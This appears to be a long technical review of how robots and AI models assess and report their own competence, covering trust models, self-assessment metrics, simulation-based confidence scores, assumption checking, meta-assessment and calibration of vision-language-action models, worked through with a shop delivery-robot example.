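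The argument is persuasive about which qualities matter. Xie and colleagues' drone supports it, since the same risk-taking attracted some people and put off others. The argument is less persuasive as a case against a general model. Centeio Jorge and colleagues' own proposal is a weighted sum of beliefs about ability, benevolence and integrity, with weights that depend on the task and the team. That is a single model with adjustable weights, and the Singapore function could take the same features as inputs. The smoky corridor is harder for any such model to explain, because people there may not have been weighing qualities at all. The Delft taxonomy is also untested. Many of its links between context and trust are presented as speculation, with a call for experiments to check them.

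Their formal scheme also requires a machine that tries to correct a person's trust to first determine how trustworthy it is for the task and team at hand. Otherwise, it can't detect whether the person trusts it too much or too little.

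## What would a machine need in order to predict its own performance?

A machine's estimate of its own ability is easiest to use and to check if it is a probability:

*P*(the result meets the standard within the time limit | task, context)

The bar means "given". For the shop's delivery robot, this probability is 0.95 in dry weather and 0.60 in rain. Changing any part of the expression can change the probability. For example, a robot that eventually delivers 95% of its parcels may deliver only 80% of them within half an hour.

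*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) defines a robot's proficiency by four factors: how likely the robot is to accomplish the task and to what extent, the time it has, the variations in its environment, and the standards that apply in the context. The words "to what extent" allow for partial success, such as filling nine bins out of ten. A single probability can't express this unless the standard sets how many bins are enough.

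Norton and colleagues also distinguish assessments made before, during and after a task. The first helps a person decide whether to send the robot. The second lets the person step in or the robot change its plan. The third can improve the robot's later behaviour and assessments.

The assessment can be an estimate of the probability or extent of success, a set of measurements that correlate with success or put bounds on it, or an explanation of what causes success or failure. Norton and colleagues describe these three forms as increasingly sophisticated and note that not every problem allows all of them. In their main example, a robot that brings bins of screws to a person building gearboxes reports that it will probably drop a bin, and the person asks why. The probability is enough for deciding whether to let the robot try, but an explanation would be more useful to someone who can change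 the conditions, perhaps by taking out half the screws.

To predict its own performance, a machine needs a description of the context, sensors to detect which context it is in, a standard of success it can check, and a record of outcomes. It also needs a rule for extending that record to new contexts and a way to detect when a case resembles nothing in the record. An engineer with the same information could make the prediction too.

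### Describing and detecting the context

Makers of self-driving cars already describe context in an *operational design domain*, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines as the conditions for which the makers designed a driving feature. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a draft that requires manufacturers to state the geographic limits, the types of road and their speed limits, the weather and lighting, and the other road users. But this kind of description only marks the domain's limits, and a car may drive much better in the middle of its domain than near the edge.

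A description can also leave out something important. In *Can You Do This?*, Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020) gave a small humanoid robot a success probability for each of its actions. They set the probability for a dance at 0.9, and the robot gave that figure when asked how likely it was to succeed. After one successful dance it answered 0.917, which is what averaging gives if the original 0.9 counts as five earlier attempts. Frasca and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities ignore the surroundings, although picking up an object may be much harder in a cluttered space than in an open one. Because the robot uses the same number for both, each failure in a cluttered space makes it underestimate its chances in an open one.

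A good description helps only if the robot can detect which conditions hold. Suppose the delivery robot's rain sensor misses half of the wet jobs. Out of 100 jobs, the robot will give ten wet ones a 95% chance of success and fail four of them. The shop's earnings fall from 0.64 to 0.58 a job, even though the robot's estimates for wet and dry weather are exactly right.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating a failure of this kind in Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system, FSD. A separate function is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. It reports that the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. NHTSA has asked Tesla for more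 evidence in *Information Request ID EA26002-01*. The crashes alone can't show how often the system warned drivers in time.

### Defining and recording success

The machine also has to know what counts as success and whether it has achieved it. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines simulated household tasks as sets of conditions that a program can check. For "put the key on the table", the key has to end up on the table, and the robot has to hold it first, so picking it up is progress and dropping it too early is a setback. Once the key is on the table, the robot no longer has to hold it.

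The researchers had eight current multimodal models, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, control an agent in these tasks and report on their own progress. The models saw images and a list of visible objects, but not the program's verdict. Sometimes the researchers made an action fail or undid an earlier step. In one run, the agent dropped the bread it was supposed to eat, and the model took the empty hand as a sign that the agent had eaten it, although the bread was in view on the floor. Even after a task had ended, when the models could review everything they had done, they generally overestimated how much of the task they had completed.

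A machine that makes this mistake will keep too favourable a record. If the delivery robot counts half of its failures in rain as successes, its record will show a success rate of 80% instead of 60%. That is above the shop's 75% threshold, so the shopkeeper will send it out. Further deliveries won't correct the error and will make the robot more certain of the wrong number. Records kept by people can have gaps too. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the regulator believes this could have led to under-reporting.

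An accurate record may still be too short. Suppose the robot has made 20 deliveries in rain without a failure. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact upper limit for the true failure rate after *n* attempts with no failures:

1 − *α*^(1/*n*)

Here *α* is 0.05 for 95% confidence, so 20 attempts give 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. A robot that fails 13.9% of the time would complete 20 deliveries without a failure 5% of the time. A common shortcut, the "rule of 3", divides 3 by the number of attempts and gives 15%.

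How long the record must be depends on the stakes. If a success gains 1 and delivery by hand gains nothing, as before, the robot needs this many successes in a row to show at 95% confidence that it is above the threshold:

| Loss from a failure | Success rate needed | Successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 11 |
| 19 | 95% | 59 |
| 99 | 99% | 299 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 2,995 |

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and come from the same context as the next job. Twenty deliveries to one street on a drizzly afternoon are weak evidence of how the machine will perform in a storm on the other side of town.

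### How finely to divide contexts

If a robot's success depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining, whether it is dark and whether the parcel is heavy, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible contexts. 300 attempts would leave at least 724 of them untried. If all contexts are equally likely, the average number untried is about 764, because some attempts fall in the same context.

Real conditions are usually less evenly spread. Suppose each of the ten holds on only a tenth of jobs, independently of the others. About a third of jobs then have none of the ten, and 300 attempts cover only about 64 contexts. Most of the 960 untried contexts almost never occur, but about one new job in nine will still fall in one of them.

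If conditions vary continuously, as temperature does, no exact context repeats. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains what this means for prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the true value a certain share of the time, such as 90%. Some methods can guarantee that share on average over all cases, without assumptions about how the data arise. To guarantee it for each exact case from a finite record without such assumptions, a method would need intervals that are infinitely wide on average, which would make it useless. The robot therefore has to assume something about how contexts are related, for example that it performs about as well at 11 degrees as at 12.

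One such assumption is that only a few conditions interact at a time. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, and that nearly all failures involve at most six. Assuming this greatly reduces the testing needed. For example, ten yes-or-no conditions form 45 pairs with four possible settings each, and six well-chosen attempts can cover all 180 combinations.

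But robots fail less predictably than software. A bug that depends on two settings will usually appear whenever both are present, while a robot that fails 40% of its wet deliveries will pass a single wet test 60% of the time. The six attempts can reveal some weaknesses but can't measure success rates. Rare combinations of more than two factors can also be deadly. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* describes a fatal crash that involved a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. It recommends measuring which combinations the tests have covered, because the number of miles driven may not show which ones were missed.

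Dividing contexts too coarsely causes the opposite problem, because success in one part of a category may not carry over to the rest. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested this with 31 datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and transport. They described a person or event to four language models and asked for the probability of a further fact about it, without giving examples to learn from. They created 316 tasks by varying which fact the models had to predict within a dataset. They scored each task by AUROC, which here measures how well the model tells "yes" cases from "no" cases, not how well it assesses itself.

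Many datasets contained both tasks on which GPT-4o mini scored above 0.9 and tasks on which it scored below 0.5, worse than guessing. The dataset a task came from explained only 19% of the variation in scores. A model that predicts most answers in a health survey well may therefore fail on the one a user needs.

Some of this variation arises because certain facts are hard for any model to predict. Ren and colleagues allowed for this by dividing each score by that of a conventional statistical model trained on the correct answers. The dataset then explained 53% of the variation. Language models seem to be better at some subjects than others, but differences in difficulty between questions hide much of this. A description of the context needs to include both subject and difficulty to predict success.

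Ren and colleagues also asked the models to rate their own skill from a description of each task. These ratings were somewhat related to actual performance for GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, but had little relation to it for the others. The spread of a model's predictions was a better guide to its performance. A model that gave nearly the same probability to every case tended to do badly, and for GPT-4o the spread accounted for about 60% of the variation in scores between datasets. In Norton and colleagues' scheme, the spread is a measurement that correlates with proficiency, and a user can calculate it without knowing any correct answers. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may rate themselves better.

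How finely to divide contexts depends on how much their success rates differ and how much evidence there is. With 20 attempts at a true rate of 60%, the measured rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Splitting those attempts into four groups of five doubles the error in each group to 22 points. Separating rain from dry weather is worthwhile because the robot's success rates in them differ by 35 points. Suppose the robot succeeds in 70% of deliveries in drizzle and 50% in a downpour. Both rates are below the 75% threshold, so separating drizzle from downpours would not change what the shopkeeper does. If a failure cost 1.5 instead of 3, the threshold would be 60%, and separating them would change what the shopkeeper does.

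Regulators face the same choice when a self-driving car moves to a new area. Under a drafting proposal for the UN guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the car's operating conditions might not need to change if they already cover the new area. But the manufacturer must amend its safety case, the documented argument that the car is safe, if the area's traffic laws or the behaviour of its road users differ from those the car has been shown to handle.

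### When the record does not apply

Even with a long, accurate record of its past performance, a robot may be unable to predict how well it will do somewhere new. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. No method can determine a classifier's accuracy in new conditions without assumptions about what has changed, even with complete knowledge of the old conditions and of the inputs in the new ones.

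An example with the delivery robot shows why. In its home town, half the pavements are icy on a winter morning. Every icy pavement glistens, but so does half of the rest, because it is wet. The robot treats every glistening pavement as icy and is right 75% of the time. In a new town, it sees that only 60% of pavements glisten, where at home 75% did. There are at least two possible reasons:

| | Icy | Wet but not icy | Dry | Robot is right |
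|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice is rarer, but icy and ice-free pavements look as they did at home | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Fewer pavements glisten, but two thirds of those that do are icy, as at home | 40% | 20% | 40% | 80% |

The robot's camera records the same thing under both explanations, and its record at home fits both equally well, so more images from the new town won't help. The robot needs either a reason to believe one explanation or some pavements where it can find out whether there was ice.

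The theorem does not rule out useful estimates. Garg and colleagues' method chooses a confidence threshold so that, in the old conditions, the share of inputs on which the classifier's confidence exceeds the threshold equals its accuracy. The method then estimates accuracy in the new conditions as the share of inputs above the same threshold. On a range of image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. But it relies on an assumption about how conditions change, and Garg and colleagues prove that it must fail for some changes.

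A cautious robot could at least decline to give an estimate when a case is unlike anything in its record, but it would have to recognise such cases, which is difficult. Many detectors treat an input as unfamiliar if the model is uncertain about it, or if the model's internal representation of it is far from those of its training examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither property is the same as unfamiliarity. For example, a robot may be unsure which of two familiar boxes it sees in dim light, yet confident that a snowdrift, which it has never seen before, is a white box. Li and colleagues find that larger models and more training data do not remove the problem.

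### When the machine changes

The record can also go out of date when the machine changes. Tesla has developed an update to the function that detects poor visibility, and its own analysis suggests the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed it or which cars had it. Two cars of the same model on the same road may therefore have different chances of warning the driver, and a record that doesn't include the software version will combine their results.

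Suppose the delivery robot has made 40 deliveries in rain and succeeded in 24, and an update then raises its true success rate from 60% to 90%. After 20 more wet deliveries, 18 of them successful, its full record is 42 successes out of 60, or 70%, so the shopkeeper still keeps it at home in rain. Using only the deliveries since the update gives the correct 90%, but with just 20 deliveries, the true rate could be as low as 72% at 95% confidence. A robot that learns from every delivery always has this problem, because its older results come from a version that behaved differently.

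The shop may not get those 20 deliveries. If the shopkeeper follows the old estimate of 60%, the robot never goes out in rain, so its record for rain stays the same even if it improves. To find out whether it has improved, the shopkeeper would have to send it out in the rain occasionally with parcels whose loss would do little harm.

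## How do robots assess their competence from models and checked assumptions?

Some robots can simulate a trip before making it, so a shopkeeper may be able to find out how the delivery robot would do in the rain without risking a parcel. These robots plan with an explicit model, which lists the situations they may meet, the actions they can take and the likely results. An engineer can inspect the plan and the assumptions behind it, which is much harder when a neural network has learned the robot's behaviour from examples.

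Part of this work grew out of a five-year, $7.5 million US programme at Carnegie Mellon, Brigham Young, Tufts and the University of Massachusetts Lowell to develop methods and metrics for robot self-assessment (The Robot Report, *Teaching robots to assess their performance*, 2018). Aaron Steinfeld of Carnegie Mellon said at the time that robots were poor at predicting how well they would do a task, sensing whether it was going well, and even recognising afterwards whether they had done it well. All seven faculty members named in the announcement later co-wrote the proficiency metrics of Norton and colleagues. Another group, centred on the University of Colorado Boulder, has worked on the same problem since at least 2016.

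### Simulating the plan

The Colorado group calls its framework Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, divide a robot's confidence into five factors:

- *Task interpretation*: has the robot correctly translated what the user wants into a goal?
- *Model validity*: does its model match the world?
- *Solver quality*, which the group has also called model quality: does its planning algorithm find good plans?
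- *Expected outcome*: how well is the plan likely to turn out?
- *Past experience*: how did similar tasks go before?

So far they have worked out how to compute only solver quality and expected outcome.

The running example is a truck that has to deliver doughnuts across a road network while avoiding a motorcycle gang. The truck plans with a *Markov decision process*, a model that gives the probability of each result of each action and a reward for each step. In one version, the truck loses 100 points for every time step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 if it arrives. The planner looks for the choice of action at each point that earns the most on average.

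To assess the expected outcome, the robot simulates its plan many times and adds up the reward in each run. The user sets a required reward, the least they would accept. Let *G* be the average amount by which runs exceed the requirement, counting runs that fall short as zero. Let *L* be the average shortfall, counting runs that meet the requirement as zero. The score is

(*G* − *L*) / (*G* + *L*)

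It is −1 if every run falls short and +1 if every run exceeds the requirement. (The full formula has another parameter, which sets how steeply the score rises and is 1 here.)

For the delivery robot, for example, a success is worth 1 to the shop, a failure is worth −3, and the requirement is 0, the value of delivering by hand.

| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 95% | 60% |
| *G* | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 |
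| *L* | 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 | 0.40 × 3 = 1.20 |
| Score | 0.80 / 1.10 = 0.73 | −0.60 / 1.80 = −0.33 |

The score is positive in dry weather, when the shopkeeper should send the robot out, and negative in rain, when the shopkeeper shouldn't. The sign is always right for someone who cares about the average result, because *G* − *L* equals the average reward minus the requirement.

Israelsen and colleagues wanted more than an average, which hides the spread of results. The spread affects the size of their score, but not whether it is positive or negative. A plan that always earns 1 scores 1. A plan that earns 12 half the time and loses 10 the other half also earns 1 on average, but scores only 0.09. Someone who must avoid losing 10 would need a different measure, or a threshold well above zero.

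The score is also easy to mistake for a probability. In one of Israelsen and colleagues' examples, a plan with equal chances of earning 25 and losing 5 scores 0.67. That is nearly as high as the delivery robot's score in dry weather, although the plan fails ten times as often. The score doesn't reflect the size of the stakes either. An even chance of winning or losing 1 scores 0, and so does an even chance of winning or losing 1,000.

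For tasks where only success or failure matters, the group uses a version that replaces *G* and *L* with the chances of meeting and missing the requirement. With a chance of success *p*, the score is 2*p* − 1, which gives the delivery robot 0.90 in dry weather and 0.20 in rain. The score is easy to convert back into a probability and check against actual success rates. But it ignores the stakes, so a shopkeeper who sent the robot out on every positive score would lose money on deliveries in the rain.

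*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), a study of how people respond to these reports, prints incorrect formulas for a score that should range from −1 to +1. The formulas average the rewards themselves instead of their distances from the requirement, and they leave out a logarithm. With the requirement at 0, as in the study, they can never give a negative score. They would give the delivery robot in rain a score of 0.24, which the study's scale translates as "fair" confidence, but the correct score is −0.33, which means "bad". The error may be only in the printed formulas and not in the software that produced the reports.

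In the truck example, a requirement of 0 means the truck must arrive within ten steps without meeting the gang. On one road network, 10,000 simulated runs produced a negative score because the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck arrived. The plan was the best possible for the model, so the low score was due to a hard task, not poor planning. On another network, where the truck had no escape, the score was −1, and it rose as the researchers added routes. However, the truck loses points for every step on the road, so the score depends more on how quickly it arrives than on how well it evades the gang.

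Most robots can't find the best plan in the time they have, so the solver-quality factor compares the robot's planner with a trusted one that has more computing power. Because running the trusted planner before every job would take too much computing, the Colorado group ran it on 341 randomly generated road networks and trained neural networks to predict how well the trusted planner would do on others. A score of 1 means the robot's planner does as well as the trusted one, and 0 means it does much worse.

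On a network of 13 junctions, planners that looked six or more steps ahead did about as well as the trusted one. On a network of 45 junctions, planners that looked 7 or 10 steps ahead did much worse than the trusted planner, which looked 25 steps ahead, and a planner had to look 22 steps ahead to match it. A planner that looked only one step ahead did fairly well, scoring 0.83, which was better than those that looked 4 to 19 steps ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that the planners in this middle range detected the gang and lost points while they hesitated. So a planner that works well on small maps may be inadequate on a larger one, and a little more computing power may not help.

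### Simulating from a record of past actions

The truck's simulation requires a model of the whole world, including the gang. *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (Frasca and Scheutz, 2022) uses a narrower model that the robot builds from its own attempts. Each basic action, such as grasping or driving to a table, has conditions that must hold before it starts and conditions that should hold if it succeeds. The robot records how often each action achieves its intended result and how long it takes. To assess a longer task, it simulates the actions in order. For each one, it checks the starting conditions, draws a result and a duration from its record, and updates its description of the world.

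If the actions are independent, the robot can multiply their separate chances of success to get the chance that they all succeed. Simulation also captures delayed effects. Suppose a robot has to pick up a parts tray, called a caddy, and take it to a desk, and the caddy slips from its gripper. Driving doesn't require holding anything, so the simulated robot continues to the desk and fails only when it tries to put the caddy down. After many simulated runs, the robot can report its chance of success, the expected time and the step most likely to fail.

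Frasca and Scheutz tested this on a Fetch robot in a small arena from a robotics competition. The robot had to collect screws, gears and gearbox parts from tables around the arena, put them in a caddy and deliver it. It first practised fetching each part 25 times and assembling the whole caddy 25 times. It then simulated each test task 15 times and carried it out 15 times.

When the task was to fetch one large gear, the simulations correctly identified picking it up as the most likely point of failure, and the predicted times were close to the real ones. The predictions were less accurate for the whole assembly. Frasca and Scheutz measured the mismatch between predicted and actual times with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, and got 0.3 for the gear and 4.9 for the assembly. In a real run, the robot also failed in a way the simulations had not predicted,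 when its motion planner couldn't find a path for the arm to pick up the finished caddy.

Small errors in a robot's estimates of its success at each step compound over a long task. If a task has seven steps, and the robot estimates from its record that each has a 97% chance of success when the true figure is 94%, it will predict an 81% chance of completing the task but succeed only 65% of the time. Practice may not reveal rare failures either, since a fault that occurs in 3% of attempts has a 47% chance of never appearing in 25 of them. Fifteen real runs are also too few to test the robot's prediction precisely.

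The method's main advantage is that the robot can assess sequences of actions it has never tried. It can also ignore irrelevant changes. If someone removes all the small gears from the arena, the robot's record for fetching large ones still applies. But the designer decides which conditions are relevant, so the robot will also ignore any relevant condition the designer left out, such as clutter around the gear.

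### When the model is wrong

Suppose the delivery robot's model leaves out the effect of rain. On a wet morning the robot simulates 1,000 deliveries, about 950 of them succeed, and it reports a score of 0.73 instead of −0.33. Running 10,000 simulations would reduce the standard error of the simulated success rate from 0.7 percentage points to 0.2, but the estimate would still be 35 points too high. A user who sees how stable the estimate is may also trust it more.

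The Colorado scores can't detect when the robot's model of the task is wrong. In *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) studied expected outcome and solver quality by assuming that the robot had perfectly understood the user and had a perfect model of the task. The model-validity factor is meant to compare the model's predictions with what the robot observes, but it is one of three factors the group can't yet compute. Until they can, a high outcome score means only that the robot would do well if its model were accurate.

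Frasca and Scheutz's robot builds its record from real attempts, so the record can't be entirely made up. But the robot practised in a well-lit arena without obstacles, while it was working properly. If its gripper jams, it will overestimate its chances of success until new failures slowly lower the recorded success rates.

A later system from the same laboratory responds faster because it keeps several records. The robot in *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices* (Thierauf, Law and colleagues, 2024) has one record for normal operation, one for a loss of motor power, and one each for a badly jammed and a slightly jammed gripper. It compares its most recent results with all four and uses the record that fits best.

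In a demonstration, the robot estimated a 0.96 chance of fetching the top of a gearbox. The researchers then secretly cut the power to its motors. At first it still estimated a 1.0 chance of driving to a screw. After several commands had failed, it switched to a different record and lowered its estimate for fetching the gearbox top to 0, although it had not tried that task since the power cut. In another test, with a slightly jammed gripper, the robot chose a large gear over a small one, correctly, because the gripper could no longer close fully. In normal operation it would have chosen the small gear, with an estimated chance of success of 0.83, against 0.77 for the large one.

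This method handles a change of context well if the robot already has a record for the new context. Thierauf and colleagues demonstrated it on faults they had prepared in advance. If a fault had no record, the robot would choose the closest match, even if it was a poor one. The robot also has to fail at something before it can detect the change.

### Checking the assumptions

A robot can sometimes detect trouble before it fails if it checks whether its algorithms' assumptions hold. For example, a mapping program may assume the camera image is clear, and a path planner may assume nothing else in the room is moving. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues have the robot monitor such assumptions and learn from past attempts how much each violation matters.

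The designer first lists the assumptions behind each algorithm and, for each assumption, writes a small program, an *alignment checker*, to test it against the robot's sensor readings. Because no list will be complete, the designer adds *progress checkers*, which measure things like average speed and the share of the route already covered. While the robot works, the results of all the checks form a list of numbers that describes its current situation.

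Separately, the planner estimates how long the rest of the task will take if every assumption holds. The robot then looks up the moments in past attempts when its checks gave results most similar to the current ones. For each moment, it has the ratio of the time the rest of the task actually took to the time the planner had predicted. It multiplies the planner's current estimate by each ratio to get a range of possible finishing times. Times from closer matches get more weight, and the probability of success is the total weight of the times that fall before the deadline.

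In a hypothetical case, a robot has 220 seconds to reach its charger. After 60 seconds, the planner's estimate for the rest of the trip is 80 seconds.

| Similar past moment | Weight | Actual time ÷ planned time | Predicted finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 60 + 80 = 140 seconds |
| B | 0.3 | 1.5 | 60 + 120 = 180 seconds |
| C | 0.2 | 2.5 | 60 + 200 = 260 seconds |

Moments A and B predict success and C predicts failure, so the robot reports an 80% chance.

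Cao and colleagues tested the method in three case studies:

| | Charger | Maze | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | A simulated robot drives to its charger | A simulated robot crosses a grid to a goal | A real robot arm arranges nine blocks on a table |
| Standard | 60 to 300 seconds, depending on the layout | A limit on steps and on collisions | 300 seconds |
| What varied | Camera noise and distortion, wheel speed and drift | Errors in the robot's model of the grid, its moves and its rewards | Camera settings and starting positions |
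| Training | 82 runs in two layouts | Models with at most one error, 50 runs each | 30 runs |
| Test | 82 runs in two other layouts | Models with two errors, 50 runs each | 30 runs |

In the charger study, the more violations the robot detected per unit of time, the longer it took, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four layouts. In all three studies, the estimates separated successes from failures well by halfway through the allotted time. They did so much earlier in the charger and block studies, because an overhead camera showed the whole scene and the robot could check most of its assumptions at once. The maze robot could sense only its immediate surroundings, so it had to move around before it could detect that its model was wrong.

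Alignment checkers were generally better than progress checkers early in a task. They also reacted faster to sudden changes. When the researchers added camera noise after 60 seconds of smooth driving, the estimate based on alignment checkers fell at once, while the estimate based on progress checkers stayed high for a long time because the robot had done well until then.

Alignment checkers failed in other cases. In the block study, a person moved each block away as the arm reached for it. The checker that should have detected movement in the scene didn't work properly, and the training runs contained nothing similar, so the estimate from the alignment checkers still rated success as more likely than failure. The progress checkers, which detected the lack of progress, brought the estimate down within 30 to 40 seconds. In the maze, the robot detected some new walls, but its estimate recovered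 after two steps because the robot was still getting closer to the goal. Soon afterwards it began to run into a wall repeatedly, and it had no alignment checker for collisions.

The most serious failure came in the charger study, when the researchers damaged a wheel so badly that the robot drove in circles. The checkers detected the problem, but the robot kept predicting that it would arrive on time. In training it had seen only milder drift, which it had often overcome, and it based its predictions on those runs because they were the closest matches. The calculation could not reflect how poor the matches were. Because the weights always add up to 1, distant matches can produce as firm a probability as close ones.

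The checkers also take a lot of work to write. In the charger study they took more than 2,700 lines of code, while the algorithms that drove the robot took about 1,100. Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex robot may rest on a "staggeringly large" number of assumptions, that checking them all could take more computing than the task itself, and that designers can't know in advance which ones will matter. Cao and colleagues' results partly address this objection. Violations tend to occur together, since a noisy camera also makes the wheels seem to malfunction, and checking only the sensors worked nearly as well as checking everything. But Cao and colleagues learned this by first building the full set of checkers, for a task with only three algorithms. A designer choosing a few checkers for a self-driving car has no such comparison.

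### Assessing the assessment

The damaged wheel suggests that a robot should also consider whether its estimate deserves belief. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, add a second model for this purpose. The *success model* is the one just described, which predicts whether the robot will complete its task. The *correctness model* predicts whether the success model is right. It uses four features:

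- how far the current situation is from its closest matches in the training data;
- how probable the success model considers the outcome it predicts;
- how much of the predicted total time has already passed;
- how much of the task the robot has completed.

The researchers trained the correctness model on a separate set of attempts, for which they knew both the prediction and the outcome.

They wanted to improve calibration as well as ranking, because reports that rank jobs correctly can still fall on the wrong side of a user's threshold. If the delivery robot reported 70% in dry weather and 40% in rain, both below the shop's 75% threshold, the shopkeeper would never send it out.

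If the shop has kept records, it can correct such reports without changing the robot. *Platt calibration* fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated probabilities into observed success rates, and *isotonic regression* fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls. Both improve calibration but hardly affect ranking, because neither reverses the order of two estimates.

Cao and colleagues compared these methods on the charger and block tasks. ECE is expected calibration error, for which lower is better.

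| | Charger: AUROC | Charger: ECE | Blocks: AUROC | Blocks: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success model | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| Success model with more training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Success model with Platt calibration | 0.911 | 0.7% | 0.774 | 1.8% |
| Success model with isotonic regression | 0.918 | 1.3% | 0.774 | 3.1% |
| Correctness model | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

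On the block task, the success model's probabilities were off by 24 points on average, and simple recalibration removed nearly all of that error. The correctness model's scores, including its much higher AUROC, can't be compared directly with the others. The last row measures how well the model separates right predictions from wrong ones, while the other rows measure how well a model separates successful attempts from failed ones. A model could separate right predictions from wrong ones partly by learning that predictions made near the end of a task are usually right, which is little use to someone deciding whether to start.

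The results for individual features support this worry. The best single feature was the share of the task completed, with an AUROC of 0.69 for the charger and 0.75 for the blocks. Before the robot sets out, this share and the share of time that has passed are both zero for every job, so only the other two features can distinguish one job from another. Using just those two, the model scored 0.78 and 0.76, but these scores cover whole attempts, not only the start.

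Surprisingly, the success model's own confidence hardly mattered once the model had the other three features. Leaving it out lowered the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.925 for the charger and from 0.948 to 0.941 for the blocks. Distance from the training data, which the success model did not use, made more difference in both tasks. It is the feature most likely to have exposed the damaged wheel, but the test doesn't show whether it would have, because the faults in this data were more of the same kinds of camera and wheel trouble. The block data are also more limited than the 13,844 samples suggest, because the samples are moments from only about 60 runs.

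A robot that uses a second model to check its first does not need an endless series of further checks, because a user deciding whether to rely on it needs only one probability. If the success model predicts success and the correctness model gives a 90% probability that this prediction is right, the chance of success is 90%, whatever probability the success model gave. If the success model predicts failure and the correctness model again gives 90%, the chance of success is 10%. On this reading, the correctness model replaces the original estimate with a better-informed one, though Cao and colleagues leave how best to combine the models to future work. A third model would be worth adding only if it had information the other two had not used, such as the weather or the age of the robot's battery. It would also need its own set of attempts to learn from, and those are hard to collect on a real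 robot.

In practice, the regress can stop when another model no longer improves predictions on attempts that none of the models has seen. But this test only covers the conditions in which those attempts were made. If the robot moves to a place where wheels break in new ways, every model in the stack may be wrong, since all of them learned from the same kind of past. An unusually large distance from the training data can warn of this, but it doesn't tell us the robot's success rate in the new place.

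## How do robots with learned policies estimate whether they will succeed?

Many newer robots run a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. People demonstrate a task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the network learns by imitation which movement comes next in each situation. These robots have no explicit plan to simulate and no list of assumptions to check.

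This training does not teach the network whether an attempt will succeed. In the demonstrations, the gripper closes around an object and the arm then carries it to its destination. A robot that has learned this sequence may close its gripper on empty air and still move to the destination. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) recorded two models doing this. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) calls it a mismatch in training. The network's confidence in the next movement can be high even after the attempt has failed, because demonstrators nearly always made that movement at that point.

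### Confidence from action probabilities

Some of these models choose movements much as a language model chooses words. OpenVLA, an open-source model, describes each action with seven numbers for the arm's motion and the gripper. It picks each number from a fixed list of values, called *action tokens*, and assigns every token a probability. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) averages the probabilities of the seven chosen tokens and treats the result as the estimated chance of success. If six tokens have a probability of 0.9 and one has 0.6, the estimate is 86%.

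Researchers tested four models on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks such as putting a wine bottle on a rack, with 500 attempts per model on each group of tasks. On one group, OpenVLA succeeded 88% of the time, and the estimates of success it made before moving had an expected calibration error of 6 points. On a group of longer tasks, it succeeded only 53% of the time, and the error rose to 38 points. Unlike OpenVLA, UniVLA must have been mostly underconfident on one group. It succeeded in 97.2% of attempts, so its estimates could be at most 2.8 points too high on average, but its calibration error was 16 points.

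Zollo and Zemel tried two corrections. The first is a *prompt ensemble*. A language model rewrites the instruction in 20 ways (such as "lift the black bowl" and "grasp the black bowl"), the robot's model computes a confidence for each wording, and the estimate is the average of these confidences. The robot still acts on the original instruction. This reduced OpenVLA's calibration error by 24% to 40% on three groups of tasks, but had little effect on some other models.

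The second correction builds on Platt scaling, another name for the Platt calibration that Cao and colleagues used. It turns a raw confidence *c* into the probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*αc* + *β*))

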